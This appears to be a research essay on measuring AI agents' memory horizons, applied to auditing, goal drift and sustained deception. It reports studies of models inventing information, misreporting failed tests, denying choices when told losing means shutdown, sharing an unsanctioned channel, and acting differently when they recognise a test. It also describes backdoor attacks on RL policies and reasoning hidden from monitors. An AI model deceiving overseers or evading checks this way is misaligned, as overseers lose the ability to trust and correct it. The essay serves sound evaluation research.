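*Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* suggests that Temporal Range, averaged over test episodes, can serve as a conservative length for an agent's history window. A window of nine observations would leave 999 of these decisions unharmed. That may be acceptable if all mistakes are about equally serious, but not if the remaining decision is whether to delete a database and the user mentioned 5,000 steps ago that the backup had failed. One such mistake can outweigh everything the agent did well, so maxima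 and very high quantiles matter more for safety than averages.

Averages are still useful. In their work on paired games, Wang and colleagues averaged recall density over many runs because a single striking run might be unrepresentative. A maximum has this weakness, so it is worth reporting only with the history that produced it and an estimate of how often such histories occur.

Random testing is a slow way to find rare cases. If one decision in 1,000 uses the long memory, a random sample of 100 decisions has about a 10% chance of including one, and it takes a sample of about 3,000 to raise that chance to 95%. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) similarly note in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that it takes at least $1/\varepsilon$ episodes to be confident that an agent's failure rate is below $\varepsilon$. One of their agents, a simulated humanoid trained for 300,000 episodes, fell about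 once in 110,000 episodes.

The researchers found falls much faster by searching for them. Earlier versions of the agent had fallen more often, so the researchers used training records to teach a second network to predict which starting positions were likely to lead to falls. They then tested the final agent from the positions with the highest predicted risk. Finding a fall took a median of 33 episodes, compared with about 10,000 when they retried positions that had caused falls in training. They could also estimate how often the agent falls in ordinary use by using predicted risk to choose a sample of positions and weighting the results.

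An auditor could adapt this to memory by predicting which histories make the agent's action most sensitive to a change in the distant past. The search would work only if earlier versions of the agent depended on the past in similar situations. Uesato and colleagues had to make the same assumption about failures.

With language models, the rare event may be the output rather than the situation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The researchers also sampled from a version of each model that was more likely to give harmful answers, and corrected for the difference. This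 needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original models directly.

Total variation distance can be small even when a rare action becomes much more likely. If an old message raises the probability of a harmful action from one in a million to one in a thousand, the action becomes a thousand times as likely, but the distance may be only about 0.001. For actions that could do serious harm, one should compare the probabilities directly.

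Uses of memory that are rare in testing can also become frequent in deployment. A service whose agents make two million decisions a day would use the 5,000-step memory 2,000 times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small set of test requests to such volumes, on the assumption that future requests resemble past ones. It also mentions deliberate search as another approach, which has its own assumptions.

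### A testing order

An auditor with access to the agent's weights could proceed as follows:

1. Write down which behaviour is in question, which changes to the past count, and how large an effect matters. List every place where old information can survive, including notes, files and the agent's own earlier actions.
2. Replace everything older than $m$ steps with the past of another real episode, doubling $m$ each time. An episode of 400 steps needs only nine values, from 1 to 256. This comes first because it removes all old copies of a cue at once. If nothing changes beyond some $m$, go to step 6.
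3. Narrow down the source by replacing blocks of observations with realistic alternatives, singly and together. Gradients can suggest where to start, but a gradient of zero is no reason to skip a block.
4. Check whether the agent does what the substituted past would call for. If it only performs worse, compare it with an agent retrained on short histories, because unfamiliar input may be to blame.
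5. Use a probe if there is a specific guess about what the agent stored. Apply the controls, then change the stored content and watch the behaviour.
6. Search for rare cases, starting with situations in which earlier versions of the agent were sensitive to the distant past. For language models, also estimate the probabilities of the few actions that would do most harm.
7. Report the effect at each lag, the largest effect found and the history that produced it, along with the number of situations tested.
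8. Repeat the tests after any retraining, since the new version may rely on a different copy of the same cue.

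## Acting long after a cue

Something a robot saw 1,000 steps ago can affect what it does now, even if its actions depend only on its last 50 observations. Its network has no direct access to the earlier observation, but the robot may have responded to it by changing something in its surroundings that it can still see.

### What a short horizon rules out

Suppose a policy depends only on the last $m$ observations, and the agent makes any random choices afresh at each step. Given those observations, the action is then independent of everything older:

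$$a_t \perp o_{1:t-m} \mid o_{t-m+1:t}.$$

Let $c$ be a cue that the agent saw before this window began. The action can contain information about $c$ only if the window does too, so

$$I(a_t; c) \le I(o_{t-m+1:t}; c),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information. In the ten-step T-maze, the last nine observations are the same whatever the sign showed. The right-hand side is therefore 0 for a window of nine, and the agent has to guess. If a smudge near the junction matched the sign 60% of the time, the right-hand side would be 0.029 bits, and no policy with that window could turn correctly more than 60% of the time.

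A horizon is measured with a threshold, which weakens the prediction because older information can still have small effects. Suppose that replacing everything older than $m$ steps changes the action probabilities by at most $\delta = 0.01$ at any step. An observer who sees one action could then guess a two-way cue correctly at most 50.5% of the time. But these effects can add up over many steps, so two runs that differ only in the old cue may diverge within $n$ steps with a probability of up to $1-(1-\delta)^n$, which is 63% for $n = 100$.

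### A lamp in place of memory

An agent whose network has no memory and receives only the present observation can still act on an old cue. Suppose it sees a sign at step 1 and, if the sign points up, presses a switch that lights a lamp for one step. Whenever it sees the lamp lit, it presses the switch again, so the lamp stays lit while the agent walks. At step 1,000 it reaches a junction, where it turns up if the lamp is lit and down if not. The turn depends on a sign that is 999 steps old. This is consistent with the bound, because the lamp in the present observation contains the full bit about the sign.

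An agent with a window of $m$ observations can do the same if it sees the mark at least once every $m$ steps. The information lasts as long as the agent keeps renewing it. If the lamp needs renewing at every step and each renewal fails 1% of the time, it has a 1.8% chance of still being lit after 400 steps. A lamp that stays on by itself or a note in a file needs no renewal, and the agent only has to look at it again.

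The network and the combined system of agent and surroundings can therefore have different horizons. Replacing an old observation in a recording measures the network's horizon, and replacing it in a live run measures the combined system's. Switching the lamp off halfway through the live runs helps show where the information was stored. The table compares the lamp agent with an agent that stores the sign in a latch and one that turns up if either its latch or the lamp indicates up. The sign pointed up in each case, and the test replaces it with a blank.

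| Agent | Recording | Live run | Live run, lamp switched off halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp only | No effect | Turn changes | No effect |
| Latch only | Turn changes | Turn changes | Turn changes |
| Lamp and latch | No effect | Turn changes | Turn changes |

The last row shows that a test using a recording can also miss memory in the network. The lamp stays lit in the recorded observations, so the agent turns upward even without the sign in its latch.

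In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) formally define such marks. They call an observation an artifact if seeing it guarantees that some other observation came earlier. Their example is a page corner folded by a reader, which implies that the page was once unfolded. They prove that a history containing an artifact can lose at least one observation without becoming less informative about the next observation. The idea has precedents in biology. Ants follow scent trails left by other ants, and Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term "stigmergy" in 1959 for termites' coordination through marks left in their environment.

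Agents that received only the present observation learned to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. When the shortest path was drawn on the floor, a simple agent with 16 adjustable weights per action collected more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. In another experiment, an agent with 256 weights left a gradually fading trail as it moved. It did at least as well as a larger agent without a trail, although it was not rewarded for leaving or following one.

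This is good evidence that agents can learn to use their own traces without anyone intending it, but weaker evidence that the traces carried old information. Each square had a faint pattern that identified it, so a large enough agent could learn the route without a trail. Even landmarks and randomly drawn paths helped some agents, perhaps by making places easier to tell apart.

### Responding after a signal has gone

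The T-maze is a good test of delayed response because nothing in its corridor indicates which sign the agent saw. Wang, Xue and colleagues used a corridor of 128 squares. Their agent with a four-vector summary always turned correctly, as did a GRU and a transformer with the full history. An agent limited to its latest 32 steps or fewer turned correctly 51% of the time.

Security researchers have studied delayed responses in backdoor attacks, in which someone who controls a policy's training makes it react to a chosen signal and behave normally otherwise. In *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied an LSTM policy that assigned computing jobs to ten virtual machines. After the signal, the policy made bad assignments for a preset number of steps, from three to seven, and then returned to normal. Average agreement between the actual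 and preset durations was 93% or more. The researchers mostly kept the response under ten steps because they expected longer ones to need larger networks and more training, but they also tested one of 42 steps.

The network may not have carried all of this by itself. The policy could see the waiting times at nine of the ten machines, and bad assignments make queues longer, so the queues could have worked like the lamp. Longer queues also lowered the rewards for later jobs, which makes it harder to tell when the bad decisions stopped.

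*TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found much longer-lasting responses in simulated robots that choose actions with the help of a learned model of their surroundings. The signal appeared halfway through an episode and stayed in view for about 16% of it, leaving about 34% of the episode after the signal had gone. The researchers measured how closely a recurrent agent's actions pointed in the attacker's chosen direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. In two tasks, the average over the rest of the episode was 0.95 and 1.00. In two others, the response gradually faded, with averages of 0.73 and 0.70.

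The response lasted well beyond the short stretch after the signal that training had covered. When training left out that stretch, the agent mostly went back to normal once the signal disappeared, so recurrence alone did not produce the lasting response.

A third system, a planner with limited memory, followed the signal while it was visible and then mostly stopped. Its later actions were only slightly closer to the attacker's choice than an untampered agent's. The conditional-independence bound would suggest this result if the signal left little trace in the environment.

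It is less clear why the response persists in the recurrent agents, which Huang and colleagues describe as "trapped in the induced behavioral trajectory". The recurrent state could be retaining information about the signal, or the agent could be reacting to the robot's odd stopping position, which appears in every new frame. Clearing the recurrent state after the signal disappears, while leaving the robot where it is, would help to separate these explanations. If the response continued, the robot's position would be enough to sustain it.

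### Keeping to a goal

A language-model agent usually receives its goal in a system prompt, a set of instructions that stays at the start of its context. The goal is therefore available at every step, however long the task. Agents can still stray from it. Researchers call this goal drift.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models as managers of a simulated stock portfolio, with 20 random seeds for each test. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, and news articles and emails pushed it towards the other goal. In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit for up to 64 steps, then return to its real goal of low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from its goal after only 16 steps. All four models drifted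 more after a longer profit phase, and they were more likely to keep the wrong stocks than to buy new ones.

The researchers then tested whether the agents drifted because the instruction was so far back. They replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and the agents drifted much less in nearly every case. When they replaced the agents' earlier responses with random strings, drift increased with the number of such responses. They conclude that the agents were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, though they call this evidence only suggestive. If they are right, the agents drifted because old actions influenced them too much, and a longer memory horizon would not have helped.

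*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. When these models instead took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the assigned goal. After a 32-step temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps.

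This takeover resembles a state swap, since the agent acts on a history that another agent produced. In a related test, the agent kept its own history, but its system prompt changed after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before it acts usually switched to the new one. Preliminary evidence from a simulated emergency room suggests that the effect of an inherited history depends heavily on the setting. All these models are older than the best ones of late 2026, so their failure rates may not apply to current agents.

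Coding agents also drift. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), agents carried out 12 requests in a row under a standing rule, while the code contained comments with arguments against the rule. GPT-5 mini, told to favour speed over repeated security checks, broke this rule more and more often, and by the ninth request was breaking it in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke it, and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in only one run. The agents rarely drifted in the opposite direction, away from security, so the drift depended on the models' existing preferences as well as the length of the task.

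The number of arguments against the rule also grew with each request, so this experiment can't show whether the length of the record had an effect of its own. Some of the arguments stayed in the code, where the agent could read them again even if its context were shortened.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that there is still no general criterion for drift, and the choice of measure can change the result a great deal. Suppose an agent invests one unit of money in the wrong stocks each quarter for five quarters, then sells them all for what it paid and buys only the right stocks for five more quarters. Arike and colleagues add up all the investments, so their drift score would be 0.33 relative to an agent that always bought the right stocks. Menon and colleagues look at the current portfolio, so their final score would be 0. The first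 score is better for counting past mistakes, and the second for predicting what the agent will do next.

### The memory curse

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, directly varied how much history the agents could see. Copies of the same language model played one of four games with each other, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, for up to 500 rounds. In each game, a player can gain in the short run by not cooperating, but everyone does better if all cooperate. The agents could see everyone's choices in the last 0 to 80 rounds, and the researchers told them in the prompt that another round would almost certainly follow.

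Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The researchers class the other ten as immune, with cooperation of at least 95%. However, their published averages show only nine at or above 95% at every history length of two rounds or more. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in six combinations.

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
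|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Public Goods | 0.0 | 75.4 | 23.1 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Traveler's Dilemma | 25.9 | 88.9 | 34.7 | 8.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Trust Game | 1.4 | 51.2 | 31.8 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-7B, Trust Game | 14.5 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Public Goods | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

"Curse" is too strong a word for some of these results. Mistral's cooperation in the Trust Game fell by only three points, and agents shown no history usually cooperated far less than those shown two rounds. Some memory clearly helps, since an agent can't reward cooperation it has no record of.

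To test whether the length of the record or its content was responsible, the researchers kept 80 rounds in view in the Trust Game but replaced all but the latest two with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models tested. Therefore, rounds more than two steps back must have affected the agents' choices, and a long record did not in itself prevent cooperation. This response to older rounds is reasonable, because a partner who has cooperated 78 times deserves more trust than one who has not.

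The record also includes the agents' own choices, so the game is another case of the lamp. One player's defection can provoke a second, which may provoke a third, so the first can still affect play hundreds of rounds after it has left a two-round window. A longer window makes such a chain harder to break. Suppose that while a defection is in view, each round has a 90% chance of passing without another. The chance of two rounds in a row without a defection, enough to clear a two-round record, is then 81%, while the chance of the 80 in a row needed to clear an 80-round record is 0.02%.

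Removing the written reasoning before each choice often reduced the decline in cooperation. In the game where this made the largest difference for Llama-3.3-70B, the model cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% with it, with 80 rounds in view. The researchers also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits from the Public Goods game. With 80 rounds in view, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games. Almost all of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate rather than to look further ahead.

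### Predictions about long tasks

A measured horizon shorter than the delay firmly predicts failure to act on a cue only if the cue appears once, leaves no trace and can't be found again. The T-maze meets these conditions, but few office or programming tasks do, because an agent can usually reopen a file. Wang, Xue and colleagues point out that even in a dark room, an agent that has forgotten where a key is can search for it again. When an agent can recover the information, a short horizon predicts repeated work more reliably than failure.

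Predicting that an agent will stop responding to an old signal requires testing the agent together with its environment and removing any marks the agent has left there.

A long horizon is a much weaker guide to what an agent will do. In the Public Goods game, with the same 80 rounds in view, one model cooperated 4% of the time and another 100%. The stock traders drifted from their instructions even though they could still read them, while some newer models followed theirs until they inherited a bad history. Testing whether an agent will follow an instruction after 5,000 steps therefore requires runs of that length, with the kinds of history the agent is likely to accumulate.

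## Whether lasting deception needs long memory

Someone who keeps up a lie for months has to remember what they said and to whom. If the same is true of AI agents, measurements of memory could help predict which agents can deceive people over long tasks. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) defines deception by behaviour, as systematically giving false information to satisfy an external incentive. This definition has the advantage of not depending on whether an agent has intentions.

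The argument has three premises:

1. To keep up a deception, an agent has to act on distant events, such as what it said earlier and to whom.
2. Information about those events has to pass through the agent's memory.
3. Researchers can measure how far back that memory reaches.

An agent with a short memory horizon should then be unable to keep up a deception, and a horizon that grows from one model to the next should be a warning. This argument holds for some deceptions, but others need much less memory.

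### Repeating a lie and keeping to it

Suppose that training rewarded a coding agent for reporting success, and it now reports every failed test as passed. The failed result is in its input when it writes each report, and the tendency to misreport is in its weights. It could therefore misreport for years with a memory horizon of one step, and replacing its earlier history would not change its reports.

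More complicated deceptions can work in the same way. An agent might hide a fault from anyone in compliance who asks about it, without remembering an earlier decision to do so, because the same network can reach that decision again each time. In general, an agent does not have to store a plan that it can work out again from what it sees now.

A false story with invented details is different. Suppose an agent tells its manager that a backup failed at 14:37 on server 6, when no backup failed. A week later the manager asks when it happened. If the failure had been real, an agent that had forgotten the time could look it up in the server's log. Because the agent invented the failure, the only record of the time is in what the agent said.

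If that record is out of reach, the agent has to guess, and it does best to give the details that are most likely in view of whatever it can still see, $v$. For several independent details, the chance of repeating them all is at most

$$\prod_j \max_c\, p_j(c \mid v),$$

where $p_j(c \mid v)$ is the probability that detail $j$ was $c$. If the agent picked the time at random from the 1,440 minutes of the day and the server from 20, this is 1 in 28,800. The story contains only about 15 bits of arbitrary information, but without them the agent will almost certainly contradict itself.

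The chance rises to 1 if the agent always invents the same time and server, or derives them from something still visible, such as a ticket number. An agent could therefore repeat a detailed story without memory, but only by using details that its weights and surroundings determine. An auditor might notice this by comparing unrelated conversations, because the same invented times would recur.

A liar mostly has to remember what it has already said. When a language-model agent talks to only one person, those statements are in the transcript, so an ordinary context window is enough as long as it reaches back to the lie. The agent needs another kind of memory for a choice it never disclosed or a story it told someone else in a separate conversation.

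### Choices that nobody wrote down

Several groups have tested whether language models can stick to a choice they haven't disclosed. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) used the game in which a host chooses a secret word and a player guesses its letters. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses the letter A. The right answer is yes for "jazz" and no for "fuzz". But if the host's only input is the public conversation, it is as likely to say yes when its word is supposed to be "fuzz" as when it is supposed to be "jazz". Baldelli and colleagues conclude that no such host can answer consistently with a fixed word while the conversation still fits more than one.

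The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word after the same conversation. It doesn't apply to a host that chooses "jazz" in every game, because that host can recompute the word on each turn. So the theorem rules out arbitrary hidden choices, but not ones that the weights determine.

In their experiments, four open models played 50 games each. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word, and in the others they asked whether it was one of five candidates that all fitted the game so far. The model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and no other. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness, as it might to help a medical student practise diagnosis. The table gives the range of pass rates across the models.

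| What the model could read | Hangman (%) | Hidden illness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2–12 | 2–26 |
| The same, plus one of four retrieval-based memory systems | 0–14 | 0–50 |
| The same, plus all its earlier reasoning | 82–98 | 16–82 |
| The same, plus a private note that it rewrites every turn | 76–100 | 18–96 |

The retrieval systems helped little because they store and search what was said in the conversation, and the secret was never mentioned. The private note was typically shorter than 100 tokens, so having a place to write mattered far more than having a large memory. But a note was not always enough. When the models decided whether to update it, their pass rates in Hangman fell to between 12% and 78%. On the hidden illness task, Qwen3-32B had the lowest score with a note, at 18%. Without a note, it tended to give away its secret by naming the illness.

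In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without saying it. They then asked whether it was a particular number, in 200 separate conversations for each number. If a model had chosen a number and answered honestly, its probabilities of saying yes to the ten numbers would add up to 1. For 11 of the models the total was below 0.05, because they almost always said no.

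A total near 1 is not evidence of memory either. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 0.985 at a less random setting because it said yes to 7 in 89.5% of conversations and to 6 in 8.5%. It could have produced the number it usually gives only when asked, without remembering one. At the standard setting, with a range of only 1 to 3, the same model had a total of 2.18, which is impossible for a player who keeps to one number and answers honestly.

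In another of their games, GPT-4o had to think of one of 60 objects and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others. It avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the lack of a hidden memory. But when they told the model its object at every step and also gave it the correct rankings by size, weight and so on, it still succeeded in only 27.5% of games, so most of the contradictions would have occurred even if the model had been shown its object.

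In a third test, which resembled a magician's trick, the model had to think of four numbers and follow instructions for rearranging them, after which two of its final answers should match. Without written reasoning, no model succeeded in more than 26% of trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, succeeded in all 150. R1 could have done this without remembering anything, by choosing four numbers at the end and then working through the instructions, which were all in the transcript.

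### Staying consistent without having chosen

Choosing late can sustain a deception over a whole conversation. In Bulls-and-Cows, a host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits and tells the player how many digits of each guess are right, and how many of those are in the right place. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) simulated a host that never settles on a number. For each guess, it picks a random number that fits all its earlier answers and replies as if that were the secret. A player needed 5.92 guesses on average against this host, the same as against an honest one, and could not have used the results to tell which host it was playing.

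Such a host needs no private memory, but it must take into account every answer it has given. A host that ignored its earlier answers on 5% of turns contradicted itself in 12% of games. One that always ignored them had contradicted itself by the fifth turn in 79% of games. A host can also benefit from never settling on a number. One that always gave the answer leaving the most numbers possible made games 41% longer without ever contradicting itself.

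A deceptive agent could similarly leave its story open and invent each detail only when asked. It would still have a long memory horizon by the measures used here, because changing one of its old statements would change what it could consistently say now. The first premise therefore holds for improvised stories too, although here the agent is remembering its own statements, which anyone with the transcript can read.

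Kocakir and Ugurdag also played five games with ChatGPT Voice in November 2026. In every game, it claimed to have chosen a number and then contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, and it rejected that guess. When asked for its number at the end, it gave one that contradicted most of its answers in four games and claimed to have forgotten it in the fifth. The games tested one product on one day, in Turkish, so they don't measure what the best current models can do.

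Huang and colleagues argue that a number the model "decides" on without writing it down leaves no trace. The weights are the same for all users, the user can see the transcript, and the key-value cache is a fixed function of the tokens the model has read. The argument is right about a random choice, because chance enters the computation only when the model picks a token. It is too strong for a choice that follows from the conversation, because the cache could contain that choice. They suggest testing recurrent models, which are built to carry a state, but the hidden state of a recurrent language model is normally a fixed function of its tokens too.

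That leaves written reasoning that the user does not see. Many systems delete it after each turn, but Kocakir and Ugurdag report that OpenAI lets developers keep it and that newer Claude models keep it by default. When the reasoning is kept, a model can record an arbitrary choice there and read it again later without showing the user, though developers may still be able to see it.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

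An agent that stores no plan has to work it out again whenever it acts. The plan's complexity then depends on how much reasoning the model can do without writing anything down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a limit on this reasoning. The paper breaks a model's computation into simple operations on at most two numbers each, and allows any number of operations to run side by side. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between two points that people can read. For example, adding eight numbers has a depth of 3, because the model can add them in pairs, add the four results in pairs, and then add the last two.

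For an ordinary transformer the readable points are the tokens, so the longest chain is a single pass through the layers. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of at most

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the context. At 131,072 tokens this is 11,662. Doubling the context adds only 20 operations to the chain, or less than 0.2%. A transformer with a longer window can therefore look further back while gaining hardly any capacity for long chains of unwritten reasoning.

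Other designs behave differently. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the number of values in each internal vector, and $T_{\text{cot}}$ is the number of reasoning steps the model takes without producing readable text.

| Design | How the limit grows |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in tokens | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Transformer that feeds its internal vectors back to itself | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |
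| Model with a lasting memory that people cannot read | No limit in these terms |

In a recurrent network, each new token can extend the chain. If a model the size of Gemma 3 27B took 100 reasoning steps in internal vectors, its limit would be about 1.2 million. The extreme case is a lasting memory of vectors, which the model could read, reason from and write back to indefinitely. The stored vectors could then contain a plan that took months to work out, so memory and unwritten reasoning would no longer be separate questions.

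These figures are upper limits. A model may be unable to use most of its depth, and the measure puts hardly any limit on reasoning that can run in parallel. But if a plan requires a long series of steps, each depending on the last, an ordinary transformer cannot recompute it internally every time it acts. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) similarly argues that no training method can compress the reasoning for such a task into a few tokens or a few internal steps. The agent would have to write down part of the plan, store it, or use a simpler one. Lying about every failed test requires almost no reasoning, so this limit does not affect it.

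The result also depends on what counts as readable. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count a model's tokens as readable only if they got their meaning from training on human material such as text, code or images, and the developer has not since repurposed them to encode something else. By this standard, depth has grown slowly in open models in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who puts the company's current frontier models within a factor of two of GPT-4.

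Their measure excludes the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning by design. If such training made a model's written reasoning unintelligible, the depth would stay the same, although a monitor could no longer follow the plan. When the depth is low, long reasoning has to pass through text, but someone still has to check that the text is informative. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a newer kind of model and concludes that it keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, but warns that future models that reason in internal vectors may not.

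### Deception over a series of tasks

The studies of hidden choices test an ability that deception might require, while Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LH-Deception*, looked for deception itself. A language model worked through 14 connected consulting tasks for a start-up, such as analysing interviews and then planning a product launch. A second model supervised it and could ask for up to three attempts at each task. Unexpected events, such as investors threatening to withdraw their money, added pressure. Afterwards a third model read the whole record and marked deceptive statements.

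Among 11 models, the share of interactions marked as deceptive ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for DeepSeek V3-0324. All 11 are much older than the best models of late 2026. Most of the deception was made-up information. A model needs no memory to invent a figure for the current request, but it does need memory to stick to that figure in later tasks.

Xu and colleagues describe "chains of deception", in which a model gradually departs from its instructions and ends up fabricating information. In one case, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to give an identifier when citing documents. The model claimed to have "internalized" the rule but kept citing incorrectly. This could be deception, but a model that had the rule in its context and applied it badly might produce the same record.

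The researchers tested whether a long view was necessary by comparing two auditors. The one that saw the whole record found 7.1% more cases than the one that saw only the step after each event. At most 12.6% of the extra cases were omissions or misstatements several turns after the event that prompted them. If the short audit found 1,000 cases, the long one would find 1,071, and no more than nine of these would be delayed deceptions that only the long audit revealed. This weakly supports the paper's conclusion that a substantial portion of the deception is displaced in time.

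The main experiments did not vary how much the working model could remember, so they can't show whether deception depended on memory. A further experiment could cut the model's history to the last few rounds and have the supervisor ask again about figures the model had invented. If the first premise is right, the model will then contradict its earlier inventions. Counting deceptive statements would not be enough, because a short memory might raise the count. If the model forgot an honest estimate and gave a new one, an auditor could think it had made one of them up.

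*Lying to Win* comes closer to holding memory constant. Models played a guessing game in which they chose an object from a short list. Every reply had a separate field for the chosen object, so the choice was always in the text the model could read. After a few questions, the researchers copied the conversation into branches and asked about a different object in each. They counted a game as deceptive if the model denied choosing any of the objects.

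| Model | No incentive to deny | Told that a yes loses the game | Told that losing means shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 1.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0.3% | 42.0% |

The models had the same access to their earlier choices in all three conditions, so a difference in memory cannot explain why the rate for Qwen3-235B rose from 0% to 42%. The incentive raised the rate, but only for some models. The measure is flawed because the models filled in the object again in every reply, so a model could write a different object in each branch and deny them all without contradicting the field next to its answer. Counting those cases separately would show how often a model denied an object while naming it in the same reply.

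### Memory outside the model, and behaviour outside the test

The second premise is true if "memory" includes everything the agent can consult, but most measurements cover only the network. An agent can write its story in a file or rely on marks it has left in its surroundings. It can also get help from other agents. For example, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another shared an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

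The person being deceived can also remind the agent of what it said. If the manager asks, "Has anyone fixed server 6 since the backup failed at 14:37?", the agent no longer has to remember either detail. Someone testing whether an agent can keep its story consistent should therefore ask open questions, such as when the failure happened, and avoid repeating anything the agent invented.

Measurement is the weakest part of the argument when deception is the concern. Even with an honest agent, tests can miss rare situations in which old information matters. A deceptive agent might also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it repeats an old lie only when it sees no sign of being checked, and otherwise tells the truth. In a test it recognises, replacing the old lie in its history would not change its answers, so its measured horizon would be short. The edit could itself reveal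 the test if the altered history looks unnatural.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider such results together with the findings on whether the model recognises evaluations. A short measured memory horizon calls for the same caution, because the agent may use older information in other settings. A long measured horizon is firmer evidence, since it rests on an observed effect. Probes may help when the measured horizon is short, because they can find a stored detail even if the agent doesn't act on it during the test.

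### Goals that reach past the episode

People who worry about deceptive AI often have in mind an agent with distant aims. Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), calls these beyond-episode goals, meaning that the agent cares about consequences that come after the period over which training rewards it. How far ahead an agent's goals extend is separate from its memory horizon, as is its planning horizon.

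An agent might see only the present observation but have weights that lead it to choose whatever makes its developers less likely to replace it. It would act on this goal at every step of every episode without remembering anything. Another agent might remember six months of correspondence and use it only to get today's invoice right. Measuring the two agents' memory horizons would not show which had the more distant goal.

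Memory becomes relevant again if a deception has to continue from one episode to the next. An agent with a long-term goal in its weights keeps that goal after a restart, but it retains details such as which server it blamed last week only if they are stored in notes, messages or a memory that survives the restart. Clearing all of these between episodes removes those details but leaves the goal and any lie that the agent can work out again from the new situation.

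### Predictions that can still be tested

The argument does support a narrow prediction about false stories with arbitrary details that the agent cannot recover from anything it can read or see. If the time since the agent told such a story exceeds its horizon, measured together with its notes and surroundings, it will usually contradict itself when someone asks about those details. This limit does not apply to repeated lies about things the agent can see, so a short horizon is no reason to trust what an agent reports about its own work.

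A longer memory horizon is a poor warning of deception by itself, because honest work also needs memory. An agent has to remember an instruction not to edit a file, a promise to a customer, or an earlier mistake that it should now correct. Suppose 10% of new models would deceive their users, and 95% of these have longer memories than their predecessors, as do 90% of the other new models. Learning that a new model has a longer memory would then raise the probability that it deceives only from 10% to 10.5%. A longer horizon does mean that developers can no longer count on a model exposing its false story by forgetting parts of it.

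Testing which old information the agent follows would be more informative. Suppose the log shows that a backup succeeded, but the agent told its manager that the backup failed. A researcher can change the log in one copy of the history and the agent's earlier statement in another, then ask again what happened. An honest agent should answer according to the log and correct its earlier statement. If the agent follows the earlier statement even when it can see the log, it may be using its memory to maintain a falsehood, or it may only be trusting its own summary too much. Offering a reward for the false version in some runs and not in others would help to distinguish these explanations.
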